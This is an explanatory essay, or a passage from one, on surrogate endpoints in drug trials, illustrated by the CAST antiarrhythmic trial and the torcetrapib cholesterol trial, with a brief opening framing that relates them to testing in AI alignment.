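# Surrogate endpoints in medicine and what they imply for fast feedback in AI alignment

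## What surrogate endpoints are and why trials use them

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a drug trial uses in place of the result patients care about. A trial of a blood pressure drug, for example, can record blood pressure after a few months instead of waiting years to count strokes. Surrogates make trials smaller and quicker, and about half of the trials behind new drugs in the United States now depend on them. They can also mislead. Some drugs improved the measurement, but more patients died taking them than taking a placebo (a dummy treatment). Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, face a similar choice. They can score a model on a test within hours or spend years observing how it behaves in real use. How far the medical experience applies to alignment is debatable.

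### Markers, outcomes and surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in the United States, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, keep a shared vocabulary called BEST. A clinical outcome, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), describes or reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". Death is a clinical outcome, and so are a stroke, pain and the ability to climb stairs. A biomarker, or marker for short, is a measured sign of some process in the body or of the body's response to treatment, such as a cholesterol level or the size of a tumour on a scan. The glossary keeps the categories apart: a measure of how someone feels, functions or survives is not a marker. A surrogate endpoint is a marker that investigators put where a clinical outcome would otherwise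 stand, because they expect a drug's effect on the marker to predict its effect on the outcome. ("Endpoint" just means the precisely defined variable that a trial analyses to answer its question.)

Blood pressure is the standard example. Most people with high blood pressure feel nothing, and the reason to lower it is to prevent strokes and heart attacks. Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat, reduces the risk of stroke. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains that a company testing a new drug can therefore measure the fall in systolic pressure instead of the fall in strokes.

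The FDA treats progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate, although its name suggests a clinical outcome. The event is often a change on a scan that the patient cannot feel. Overall survival, the time until death from any cause, is a clinical outcome. An endpoint that can be measured early is not necessarily a surrogate. Exercise tolerance in a heart failure trial changes long before death rates do, but the glossary classes it as an intermediate clinical endpoint because it measures how the patient functions.

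### Randomised trials, hazard ratios and phases

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to either the drug or a comparison, often a placebo. The groups, called arms, therefore differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the drug.

Trials that count events usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event in the treatment group divided by the rate in the comparison group. If 4 in 100 patients on the drug die each year against 5 in 100 on placebo, the hazard ratio for death is about 0.8. A ratio of 1.25 would mean the death rate was a quarter higher on the drug. The ratio is purely relative, so a fall from 5 to 4 in 100 and a fall from 5 to 4 in 10,000 both give about 0.8. It normally comes with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes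 1, the trial has not shown a difference in either direction.

Drug testing in people runs in phases. Phase 1 looks for a tolerable dose in a small group. Phase 2 screens the drug, typically in up to a few hundred patients, to see whether it does anything worth pursuing and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with placebo or existing treatment in larger numbers, and regulators normally decide on the drug's use from these results. (The trials that carry an approval are "pivotal" trials. Most are phase 3, though in cancer some are smaller.)

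Phase 2 trials are hard to run without markers. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) points out that a small early trial can rarely show a change in a clinical outcome, so developers look for signs of biological activity instead. For drugs aimed at B lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, researchers have chosen doses for the later outcome trials by looking for the dose that reduces the cells as far as possible. If the marker misleads them, the result is a failed phase 3 trial or a good drug dropped. A misleading marker does more harm in phase 3, because there may be no later trial to reveal the mistake before doctors prescribe the drug. Most of the dispute over surrogates is about using them for decisions in phase 3, and hardly anyone objects to using them for screening in phase 2.

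### The arithmetic of speed

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Designers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when the drug does nothing. The standard formulas represent these choices as 0.84 and 1.96.

Take first a marker that varies from patient to patient, and let *d* be the shift the trial should detect, in standard deviations (the usual measure of that spread). Each arm then needs

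n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

patients. For a shift of 0.3 standard deviations this gives about 175. If systolic pressure had a standard deviation of 15 mmHg among the patients, that would be a drop of 4.5 mmHg.

For deaths, let *p* be the proportion who die on placebo and *q* the proportion who die on the drug. Each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

patients. A fall from 5% to 4% is a worthwhile effect, one death in five prevented, and detecting it takes about 6,700 patients per arm.

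| Endpoint | Effect to detect | Patients per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | Shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| Marker | Shift of 0.15 standard deviations | about 700 |
| Death | Fall from 5% to 4% | about 6,700 |
| Death | Fall from 5% to 4.5% | about 28,400 |

The mortality trial needs far more patients because only about 600 of its roughly 13,400 patients die, and the comparison depends on how those deaths divide between the arms. In contrast, every patient has a blood pressure, so every patient adds information about the drug's effect on it. In standard deviations, a fall in mortality from 5% to 4% is a shift of just under 0.05, about a sixth of the 0.3 shift in blood pressure, and the number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the shift. The mortality trial also takes longer. If 1% of the placebo patients die each year, it needs about five years of follow-up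 to reach 5%, whereas blood pressure responds to a drug within weeks.

The trial with 13,400 patients would measure the drug's effect on deaths, while the marker trial with 350 would show only whether the drug moves the marker. Any evidence about deaths would have to come from outside the marker trial. A trial that small could also easily miss harm. If the drug doubled mortality from 5% to 10%, a trial with 175 patients per arm would have only about a 43% chance of detecting the increase, even with follow-up long enough for all those deaths to occur. Marker trials usually stop well before then.

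The time surrogates save varies widely. Dawoud, Naci and colleagues, in *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation*, cite an estimate that surrogates shorten the clinical development of cancer drugs by about 11 months compared with measuring overall survival. That is useful, but much less than the years suggested by the blood pressure example, presumably because advanced cancer kills quickly. Surrogates should save the most time in slow diseases with rare events, and Dawoud and colleagues would limit them to chronic diseases largely for this reason.

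Ethics can be as important a reason as speed for using a surrogate endpoint. It would now be unethical to leave patients with high blood pressure on placebo for years to see how many have strokes. A trial could instead test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one at preventing strokes, but the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) describes such trials as very long, costly and possibly infeasible.

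Companies run trials much too small to measure modest effects on mortality. In *CLINICAL TRIAL EVIDENCE SUPPORTING FDA APPROVAL OF NOVEL AGENTS IN 2024*, Sanchez, Wright and Agboola examined 54 drugs and found a median of 193 participants in the evidence for approval. For 72% of the drugs, that evidence was a single pivotal trial.

### Prognosis, drug activity and surrogacy

People often say that a marker "predicts" something without saying what, and this causes much of the confusion about surrogates.

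A prognostic marker predicts the course of a disease, but changing the marker doesn't necessarily change that course. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have higher counts of CD4 cells (immune cells that the virus destroys) are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. But giving the mother interleukin-2 late in pregnancy to push her count towards normal has no effect on transmission, the biostatistician Thomas Fleming said in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), because the count is not part of the mechanism by which the virus passes to the child. The count is still a good guide to which babies are at risk. As Fleming put it, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". The best-known case is CAST, a trial of drugs that suppressed a heart-rhythm sign of sudden death but raised mortality.

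A pharmacodynamic marker shows that a drug is doing something in the body. Cystic fibrosis patients have very salty sweat because a protein that carries chloride is faulty, and some newer drugs make the protein work better. A fall in sweat chloride is good evidence that such a drug has reached its target, but it does not by itself show that patients will breathe more easily or live longer. The FDA's published list of surrogates for drug approval uses a different measure for cystic fibrosis, the volume of air a patient can force out in one second, which is closer to what the disease damages.

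Activity markers can also miss a benefit. Fleming recalled a trial of gamma-interferon in children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder that leads to serious infections. The drug was supposed to help white blood cells kill bacteria, and the researchers first planned to use bacterial killing as the endpoint, partly to spare the children in the placebo group a year of injections three times a week. They worried that the marker might be misleading, so they ran a 12-month trial with a clinical endpoint instead. The drug reduced that endpoint by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so a trial that relied on the marker would have missed an effective treatment.

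A surrogate is harder to establish than either of these, because the drug's effect on the marker must predict its effect on the outcome. Investigators cannot show this by observing untreated patients or by showing that the drug changes the marker. The main evidence has to come from trials in which a treatment changed the marker and investigators also counted outcomes, preferably several trials with different drugs. One marker may serve more than one of these purposes. In polycystic kidney disease, total kidney volume helps investigators identify patients whose kidney function is likely to decline, and the FDA also lists it as a possible surrogate. Its success in predicting decline is only weak evidence that it will work as a surrogate.

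### The FDA's three grades

The FDA grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale from biology or population studies, but not enough clinical data to confirm it. It can support accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease while a further trial checks the benefit. One example is the reduction of amyloid plaques in the brain for Alzheimer's disease. A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. It can support traditional approval without a further trial of the outcome. Validated surrogates include blood pressure, LDL cholesterol for cardiovascular events, and the amount of HIV in the blood for control of HIV disease.

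A surrogate's grade applies only to a particular use. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is validated for the damage diabetes does to small blood vessels, which is a narrower claim than saying that lowering it is good for diabetics. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* says that acceptance depends on the disease, the patients, the drug's mechanism and the other treatments available. The FDA accepts blood pressure for hypertension drugs whatever their mechanism, but bone density can support approval of an osteoporosis drug for men only after the drug has prevented spinal fractures in women past menopause. If later trials of a drug with accelerated approval fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of the table.

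The table does not say how strong the evidence for each entry is, an omission that the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticises. According to MDedge, Joshua Wallach's group searched for meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) covering surrogates in more than three dozen chronic diseases other than cancer. The group found none for 59% of the markers, and few of the rest had strong evidence of a link with clinical outcomes. Some of these markers may still be sound, since the FDA also weighs biological mechanism and its own unpublished analyses. But the FDA's acceptance of a surrogate is a regulatory decision, and outsiders cannot tell from it how well the marker predicts clinical outcomes.

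### How many approvals rest on surrogates

Estimates of surrogate use differ because some researchers count trials while others count drugs or uses of drugs. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* reports that 49% of the pivotal trials behind new approvals between 2002 and 2012 used surrogates. For 2020, Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, found that nearly half of 75 pivotal trials for 49 new drugs had a surrogate as a primary endpoint. Dawoud and colleagues report that the share of studies using surrogates alone rose from under 50% in the mid-1990s to roughly 60% in 2015–17, with almost 80% in cancer. About half is therefore a fair overall figure, and cancer is well above it. Because these studies count different things, it is harder to tell whether the overall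 share is still growing.

Brian Shkabari and colleagues analysed 385 adult cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025 and found that most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. The FDA also grants accelerated approvals, which require a later trial, and had granted 333 of them on a surrogate by the end of June 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

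*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count. The FDA grants breakthrough status to drugs that look much better than existing treatment in early testing, and gives their developers closer help. Of the 157 approvals with that status through the end of 2023, all 52 accelerated approvals and 61 of the 105 traditional ones rested on surrogates alone. For 22 of those 61, the FDA's own table did not list the surrogate for the disease being treated. The FDA required a later study to confirm efficacy for all the accelerated approvals, but for only 4 of the 61 traditional ones.

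## A marker that predicts death need not cause it: the CAST trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so they widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats, expecting the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), run by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), compared the drugs with placebo. More than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on placebo.

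### The case for suppressing the beats

Between 8 and 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, and about half of those deaths were sudden, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors presumed that most of the sudden deaths came from ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping. An extra beat at the wrong moment can set off fibrillation, and patients with these arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms) were two to four times as likely to die as patients without them. Cardiologists therefore had both a mechanism and a correlation.

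Researchers had considered that the beats might be only a sign of a badly damaged heart. CDEK's registry entry for the pilot study, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, cites population studies in which the beats seemed to add to the risk independently of the damage. For instance, they predicted death even after researchers adjusted for the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle that each heartbeat pumps out.

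The trials were less encouraging. Beta blockers reduced deaths, but they have many effects besides suppressing extra beats. No trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit, and a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that the drugs reduced death rates (Testing Treatments, *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*). Supporters of the drugs could reasonably reply that the trials were small and that most had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. In a trial of aprindine, for example, 12 patients on the drug and 16 on placebo died within a year, too few deaths to show whether the drug reduced mortality.

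Flecainide reached the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones with symptoms when the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Doctors also used them to suppress benign extra beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes a large marketing campaign that played down the drugs' tendency to cause arrhythmias. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989.

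### The pilot study

The NHLBI first ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS) to see whether a trial large enough to measure an effect on deaths was feasible. Investigators randomly assigned 502 patients with frequent extra heartbeats, 6 to 60 days after a heart attack, to one of four drugs or placebo and followed them for a year. The target was to reduce extra beats by at least 70% and runs of them by at least 90%. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010), 83% of patients on flecainide met the target, compared with 37% on placebo.

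The 37% on placebo is surprisingly high, but extra beats vary a great deal from day to day and tend to decline in the months after a heart attack. In *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction* (Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1991), 27% of the 100 placebo patients appeared to have responded to treatment after one 24-hour recording, and 48% had done so at least once after six recordings. A doctor who adjusted the dose and repeated the recording until it looked good would often have credited the drug with a chance fluctuation.

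CAPS could show very little about survival. *Classification of deaths after myocardial infarction as arrhythmic or nonarrhythmic* (1989) counts 45 patients who died or had a cardiac arrest, an average of nine in each of the five arms. With so few, even a doubled death rate would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The study did show that the drugs changed the marker and that most patients kept taking them. The NHLBI included encainide, flecainide and moricizine in the full trial and dropped the fourth drug, imipramine.

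### How CAST worked

Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a plan to randomise 4,400 patients. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the NHLBI's summary, and the registry entry describe these steps:

1. Investigators recruited patients between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra beats an hour and no more than mild symptoms from them. Patients also needed an ejection fraction of 55% or less, or 40% or less if the heart attack was over 90 days old. (A healthy heart pumps out more than about 55%.)
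2. Each patient then took one of the drugs openly while doctors adjusted the treatment and repeated the recordings. To continue, a patient had to tolerate a drug that cut extra beats by at least 80% and runs of them by at least 90%.
3. Investigators randomly assigned the patients who passed to stay on the drug that had worked or to switch to a matching placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew which.
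4. The investigators counted deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, and deaths from any cause.

The *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 2,309 patients had entered the second step by the end of March 1989, and that 1,727 of them (75%) had passed it and been randomised. Every patient in the comparison therefore had a good marker response before it began. This favoured the drugs, because patients they failed to help or made ill at the start had already been excluded.

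The design also removed a bias that would have misled doctors in ordinary practice, because both groups that CAST compared were made up of patients whose beats the drugs had suppressed. Across CAST and its sequel, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose beats were hard to suppress. The easily suppressed patients tended to have healthier hearts, but a difference of about a third remained after adjusting for that. A cardiologist comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who didn't would have seen the responders live longer, and might well have credited the drugs.

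### The deaths

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised to find 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, compared with 22 among 725 on placebo. The NHLBI stopped both drugs within days. The final analysis, published in 1991, included some later patients and events. NEJM Journal Watch gives its totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, over an average of ten months.

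These come to 8.3% and 3.5%, so patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2.5 to 7.2 points, or from one extra death for every 40 patients to one for every 14.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
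| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal arrhythmias were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning of the extra deaths. Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the excess continued throughout the follow-up. The deaths did not cluster in the first days of treatment, when doctors expected any drug-induced arrhythmias to appear.

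Moricizine had shown no significant harm by then, so the NHLBI continued the trial with it alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains the changes to the protocol. The investigators sought higher-risk patients, with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and a heart attack within the past 90 days, and allowed a higher dose. They also added a control group to the opening phase, in which CAST had given everyone a drug.

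In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. CAST's original design had no comparison group during those days, so it could not have measured this harm. Among patients who went on to the long-term phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. The NHLBI stopped the trial in August 1991, partly because of the early deaths and partly because the trial had less than an 8% chance of showing a survival benefit if it continued.

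### A sign of damage, or drugs that provoke fatal rhythms

One explanation is that the extra beats were a sign of heart damage rather than a cause of death. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 200 have badly damaged hearts and 800 have mild damage. Of those with bad damage, 150 have frequent extra beats, and the group's death rate is 20% with or without them. Of those with mild damage, 100 have frequent extra beats, and the death rate is 4% with or without them. Overall, 34 of the 250 patients with frequent extra beats die (13.6%), compared with 38 of the 750 others (5.1%). The beats predict a death rate 2.7 times as high, which is within the range cardiologists actually saw, but eliminating them would prevent no deaths.

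Researchers in the 1980s tried to rule this out by adjusting for ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps. But two hearts that pump equally well can differ in how much scar they contain or how much muscle is short of blood. If those features cause both extra beats and deaths, the beats will still predict death after the adjustment.

This explanation accounts for a drug that does no good, but it can't by itself account for the extra deaths in CAST. If the beats were harmless and the drugs only removed them, the two groups would have died at the same rate. There were 37 extra deaths because the drugs also killed patients directly.

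There is a plausible mechanism for the deaths. Flecainide blocks the sodium channels that start the electrical signal in each heart muscle cell, which slows the signal as it crosses the heart. In muscle short of blood (ischaemic muscle), the signal is already slow and uneven. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes how slowing the signal further can block it in one place and let it circle back through another, exciting muscle that has just recovered. This loop can turn into fibrillation. Blocking the sodium channels presumably also suppressed the extra beats, in which case the same action improved the marker and caused the fatal rhythm.

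Experiments on dogs fit this account. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide provoked arrhythmias during acute ischaemia at around 0.75 micromoles per litre, which is within the range that doctors aim for in patients. In dogs with healed heart attacks, it took a concentration about 20 times as high. The arrhythmia was usually fibrillation during acute ischaemia, and a fast but more organised rhythm in the dogs with healed heart attacks.

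The human evidence for an interaction with ischaemia comes mostly from a subgroup of CAST. Doctors divide heart attacks by whether they leave a mark called a Q wave on the electrocardiogram. Attacks without one tend to leave more living muscle that is still short of blood. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide* gives these rates of death and cardiac arrest:

| Type of heart attack | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Ratio |
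| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without Q wave | 8.7% | 1.0% | 8.7 |
| With Q wave | 7.8% | 4.6% | 1.7 |

The difference between the ratios is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), and the drugs suppressed premature beats about equally well in both types. Still, I would not rely heavily on the 8.7.

The drug groups did about equally badly. The contrast comes almost entirely from the placebo groups, where a rate of 1.0% means very few events.

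The deaths from other heart causes also suggest that the drugs were dangerous mainly during ischaemia, when the heart's blood supply fails. New heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after one, against 3 on placebo. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contraction, so a patient taking it may have been less able to survive a new attack. Ischaemia can happen at any time, which would also explain why the excess deaths continued for months. The investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism was unknown. Later evidence makes ischaemia the most likely explanation but does not prove it.

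Both explanations are probably right. The first accounts for the missing benefit and the second for the harm. CAST provides much stronger evidence for the second. It measured only the net effect of each drug, so it can't rule out that suppressing the beats saved a few patients while the drugs killed more. The evidence that the beats were mostly a sign of damage comes from the many trials that found no benefit, and from beta blockers, which improve survival, apparently without relying on suppressing the beats.

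Extra beats can weaken the heart by themselves when they make up a large share of all heartbeats. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of 20 such patients in whom flecainide cut the extra beats from 36% of heartbeats to 10%, while the average ejection fraction rose from 37% to 49%. The series had no comparison group, and ejection fraction is another marker, but the example shows why a finding about extra beats after a heart attack doesn't apply to every disease that produces them.

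Cardiologists still disagree about how widely CAST's finding on flecainide applies, and they continue to use the drug for atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers. Karakasis and colleagues note that over a third of CAST's patients had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, and that recent observational studies have found no excess deaths in selected patients with stable coronary disease. In the largest of these studies, however, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on an alternative, with a hazard ratio of 3.8. Doctors chose which drug each patient received in all of these studies, so none can overturn a randomised result.

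### The objection to a placebo arm

Before the results came in, some cardiologists thought it unethical to give placebo to patients with a known risk factor for sudden death. CAST's design strengthened this objection, because doctors first found a drug that suppressed a patient's abnormal heartbeats and then randomly assigned the patient to stay on it or switch to placebo.

The objection depended on the drugs saving lives, which no trial had shown. Unlike patients denied blood pressure drugs, those on placebo in CAST gave up only an unproven treatment, and fewer of them died than patients on the drugs. The trial was justified because no one knew beforehand whether the drugs helped, and because a safety board could stop it early. The result alone would not have justified it, since the drugs might have worked and more of the placebo patients might have died.

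Without a placebo arm, probably no one would have discovered the harm either. Pratt and Moye report that the companies' databases covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs and showed no sign of it. The death rate in CAST's drug group works out to about 10% a year, within the 8 to 15% that doctors expected after a heart attack, so a doctor who saw those deaths would have blamed the disease. Only the unusually low death rate on placebo showed that these patients should have been doing much better.

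### How many people the drugs killed in routine use

The best-known estimate of deaths from antiarrhythmic drugs comes from the journalist Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) set out to test it in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, which quotes Moore's claim that the drugs killed more than 50,000 people in two years while CAST was enrolling. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year and says that the drugs killed more Americans annually than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. More than 40,000 Americans were killed in action in Vietnam, so this comparison goes beyond Moore's figure, which works out to about 25,000 a year.

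CAST's results put a rough ceiling on the number of deaths encainide and flecainide caused. Excess mortality of 4.8 percentage points in ten months is about 5.8 points a year, so if all 200,000 users had faced the same risk as CAST's patients, the drugs would have killed about 11,600 of them a year. But many users had never had a heart attack and took the drugs for other rhythm problems. If a quarter of all users faced the same risk as CAST's patients and the rest came to no harm, the figure would be about 2,900, though nobody knows the right fraction. Reaching 25,000 a year would require also counting the older antiarrhythmic drugs and assuming that they were similarly dangerous.

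Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no bump as sales of the two drugs rose and no sudden drop after CAST, when sales of their class fell by 75%. They concluded that an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have stood out. In a population of about 245 million, 6,000 deaths is roughly 2.4 per 100,000, or about half the usual yearly decline.

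This is decent evidence against a large surge in deaths from the new drugs, though it depends on assuming that the decline would otherwise have been linear. It is weaker evidence against Moore's broader claim. Total sales of the wider class of drugs fell slightly in the two years before CAST, so encainide and flecainide were largely replacing older drugs. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, the switch would have left the death rate unchanged, and the method would have missed a steady number of deaths from the whole class. The trial and the statistics are both compatible with the two drugs causing a few thousand deaths a year, but the evidence for tens of thousands is poor.

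## Drugs act beyond the marker: torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and intensive glucose lowering

Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats and also provoked fatal rhythms, and CAST measured the sum of the two. Any drug's effect on a clinical outcome divides in the same way:

total effect on the outcome = effect through the marker + effect through every other route

A drug's effect on the outcome through the marker depends on how far the drug moves the marker and how much the outcome then changes. A marker trial measures the first, and investigators estimate the second from other studies. They usually cannot estimate effects that bypass the marker, because nobody yet knows what else the drug does.

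The hazard ratios for a drug's effect through the marker and for its other effects roughly multiply. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a fifth through the marker (0.8) and raises it by half in some other way (1.5). Its overall hazard ratio is 1.2, so it kills more patients than it saves, but it would easily pass a trial that measured only the marker.

A trial that counts deaths measures a drug's total effect on mortality, but doesn't separate the effect of moving the marker from the drug's other effects. A bad result may mean that the marker was never a cause of the outcome, in which case companies should stop designing drugs to move it. It may also mean that the drug did harm in some other way, in which case a drug without that side effect might work. The best way to find out is to test other drugs that move the same marker, as happened in the case of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug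 that Pfizer abandoned in 2006.

### Torcetrapib

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles deposit it in artery walls, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles can carry it back to the liver. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. *High-density lipoprotein cholesterol and cardiovascular disease* (Gordon, Probstfield et al., 1989) analysed four American studies and found that each extra 1 mg/dl of HDL cholesterol was associated with about 2% less coronary disease in men and 3% less in women. These figures are adjusted for age, blood pressure, smoking, weight and LDL cholesterol.

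Torcetrapib blocks cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. The idea of blocking CETP came from Japan, where researchers had found people with a faulty CETP gene and extremely high HDL.

Pfizer's outcome trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease or diabetes. Everyone first took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, until their LDL was below 100 mg/dl, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). Investigators then randomly assigned patients to add torcetrapib or a placebo, and planned to follow them for four and a half years. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. The safety board had just counted 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group, Patient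 Care Online reported. Earlier that week, a Pfizer executive had told investors that the company was preparing to seek FDA approval.

HDL rose by 72% from its starting level and LDL fell by 25%. The final figures were:

| | Torcetrapib plus atorvastatin (7,533 patients) | Atorvastatin alone (7,534 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in HDL at 12 months | +34.2 mg/dl | +0.5 mg/dl |
| Change in LDL at 12 months | −21.5 mg/dl | +0.9 mg/dl |
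| Change in systolic blood pressure | +5.4 mmHg | +0.9 mmHg |
| Major cardiovascular events | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 93 | 59 |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
| Deaths from other causes | 40 | 20 |

(Four deaths in each group fall into neither category.) The hazard ratio was 1.25 for cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death (1.14 to 2.19). There was about one extra death for every 220 patients over 18 months, a much smaller absolute harm than in CAST. A trial with a few hundred patients would almost certainly have missed it.

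The observational data had pointed to a large benefit. If coronary events fall by 2% for each extra 1 mg/dl of HDL, a difference of 34 mg/dl should cut them by half. This extrapolates well beyond the HDL levels most people have, but calculations like it made the drug look promising. The fall in LDL should have helped too. Trials of other drugs suggest that each 38.7 mg/dl reduction in LDL cuts events by about 22%, which would mean about 13% fewer events here, although 18 months is probably too short to get the full benefit.

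These estimates give a rough idea of how much harm torcetrapib must have done by other routes:

| Assumption about HDL | Expected hazard ratio through cholesterol | Observed hazard ratio | Ratio needed from other routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It protects as much as the observational data suggest | 0.44 | 1.25 | nearly 3 |
| It has no effect, and only LDL matters | 0.87 | 1.25 | about 1.4 |

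It is hard to believe that a drug already tested for several years would have a side effect that nearly triples cardiovascular events. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a critical review of the HDL hypothesis, makes a cruder version of this argument. It adds percentages that should be multiplied, and it mistakes the 25% rise in cardiovascular events for a rise in mortality. Its main point, that much of the expected benefit from raising HDL probably never existed, still holds after these corrections. But the review goes too far when it also doubts that side effects explain the drug's failure. A useless marker can explain why torcetrapib didn't help, but something else must have caused the extra heart attacks and deaths.

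### How torcetrapib did harm

The leading suspected cause of the harm is aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Patients on torcetrapib had higher aldosterone, sodium and blood pressure. After a year, 2.3% of them had low potassium, compared with 0.6% of patients not taking the drug. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) describes experiments in which torcetrapib made adrenal cells produce more aldosterone. The drug had the same kind of effect in animals that have no CETP, so blocking CETP can't be the cause. Staff of NewAmsterdam Pharma co-wrote the review, and the company is developing a newer CETP inhibitor, so it has an interest in attributing the harm to torcetrapib itself, but the animal evidence is still convincing.

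The rise in blood pressure alone probably doesn't explain torcetrapib's harm. In 2021 the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled many trials and found that a 5 mmHg reduction prevents about a tenth of major cardiovascular events. A rise of 4.5 mmHg should therefore increase events by about 10%, much less than the roughly 40% that torcetrapib's other effects must account for. Rader (2007) points out in *Illuminating HDL* that aldosterone can also damage blood vessels directly, by inflaming them and impairing their lining.

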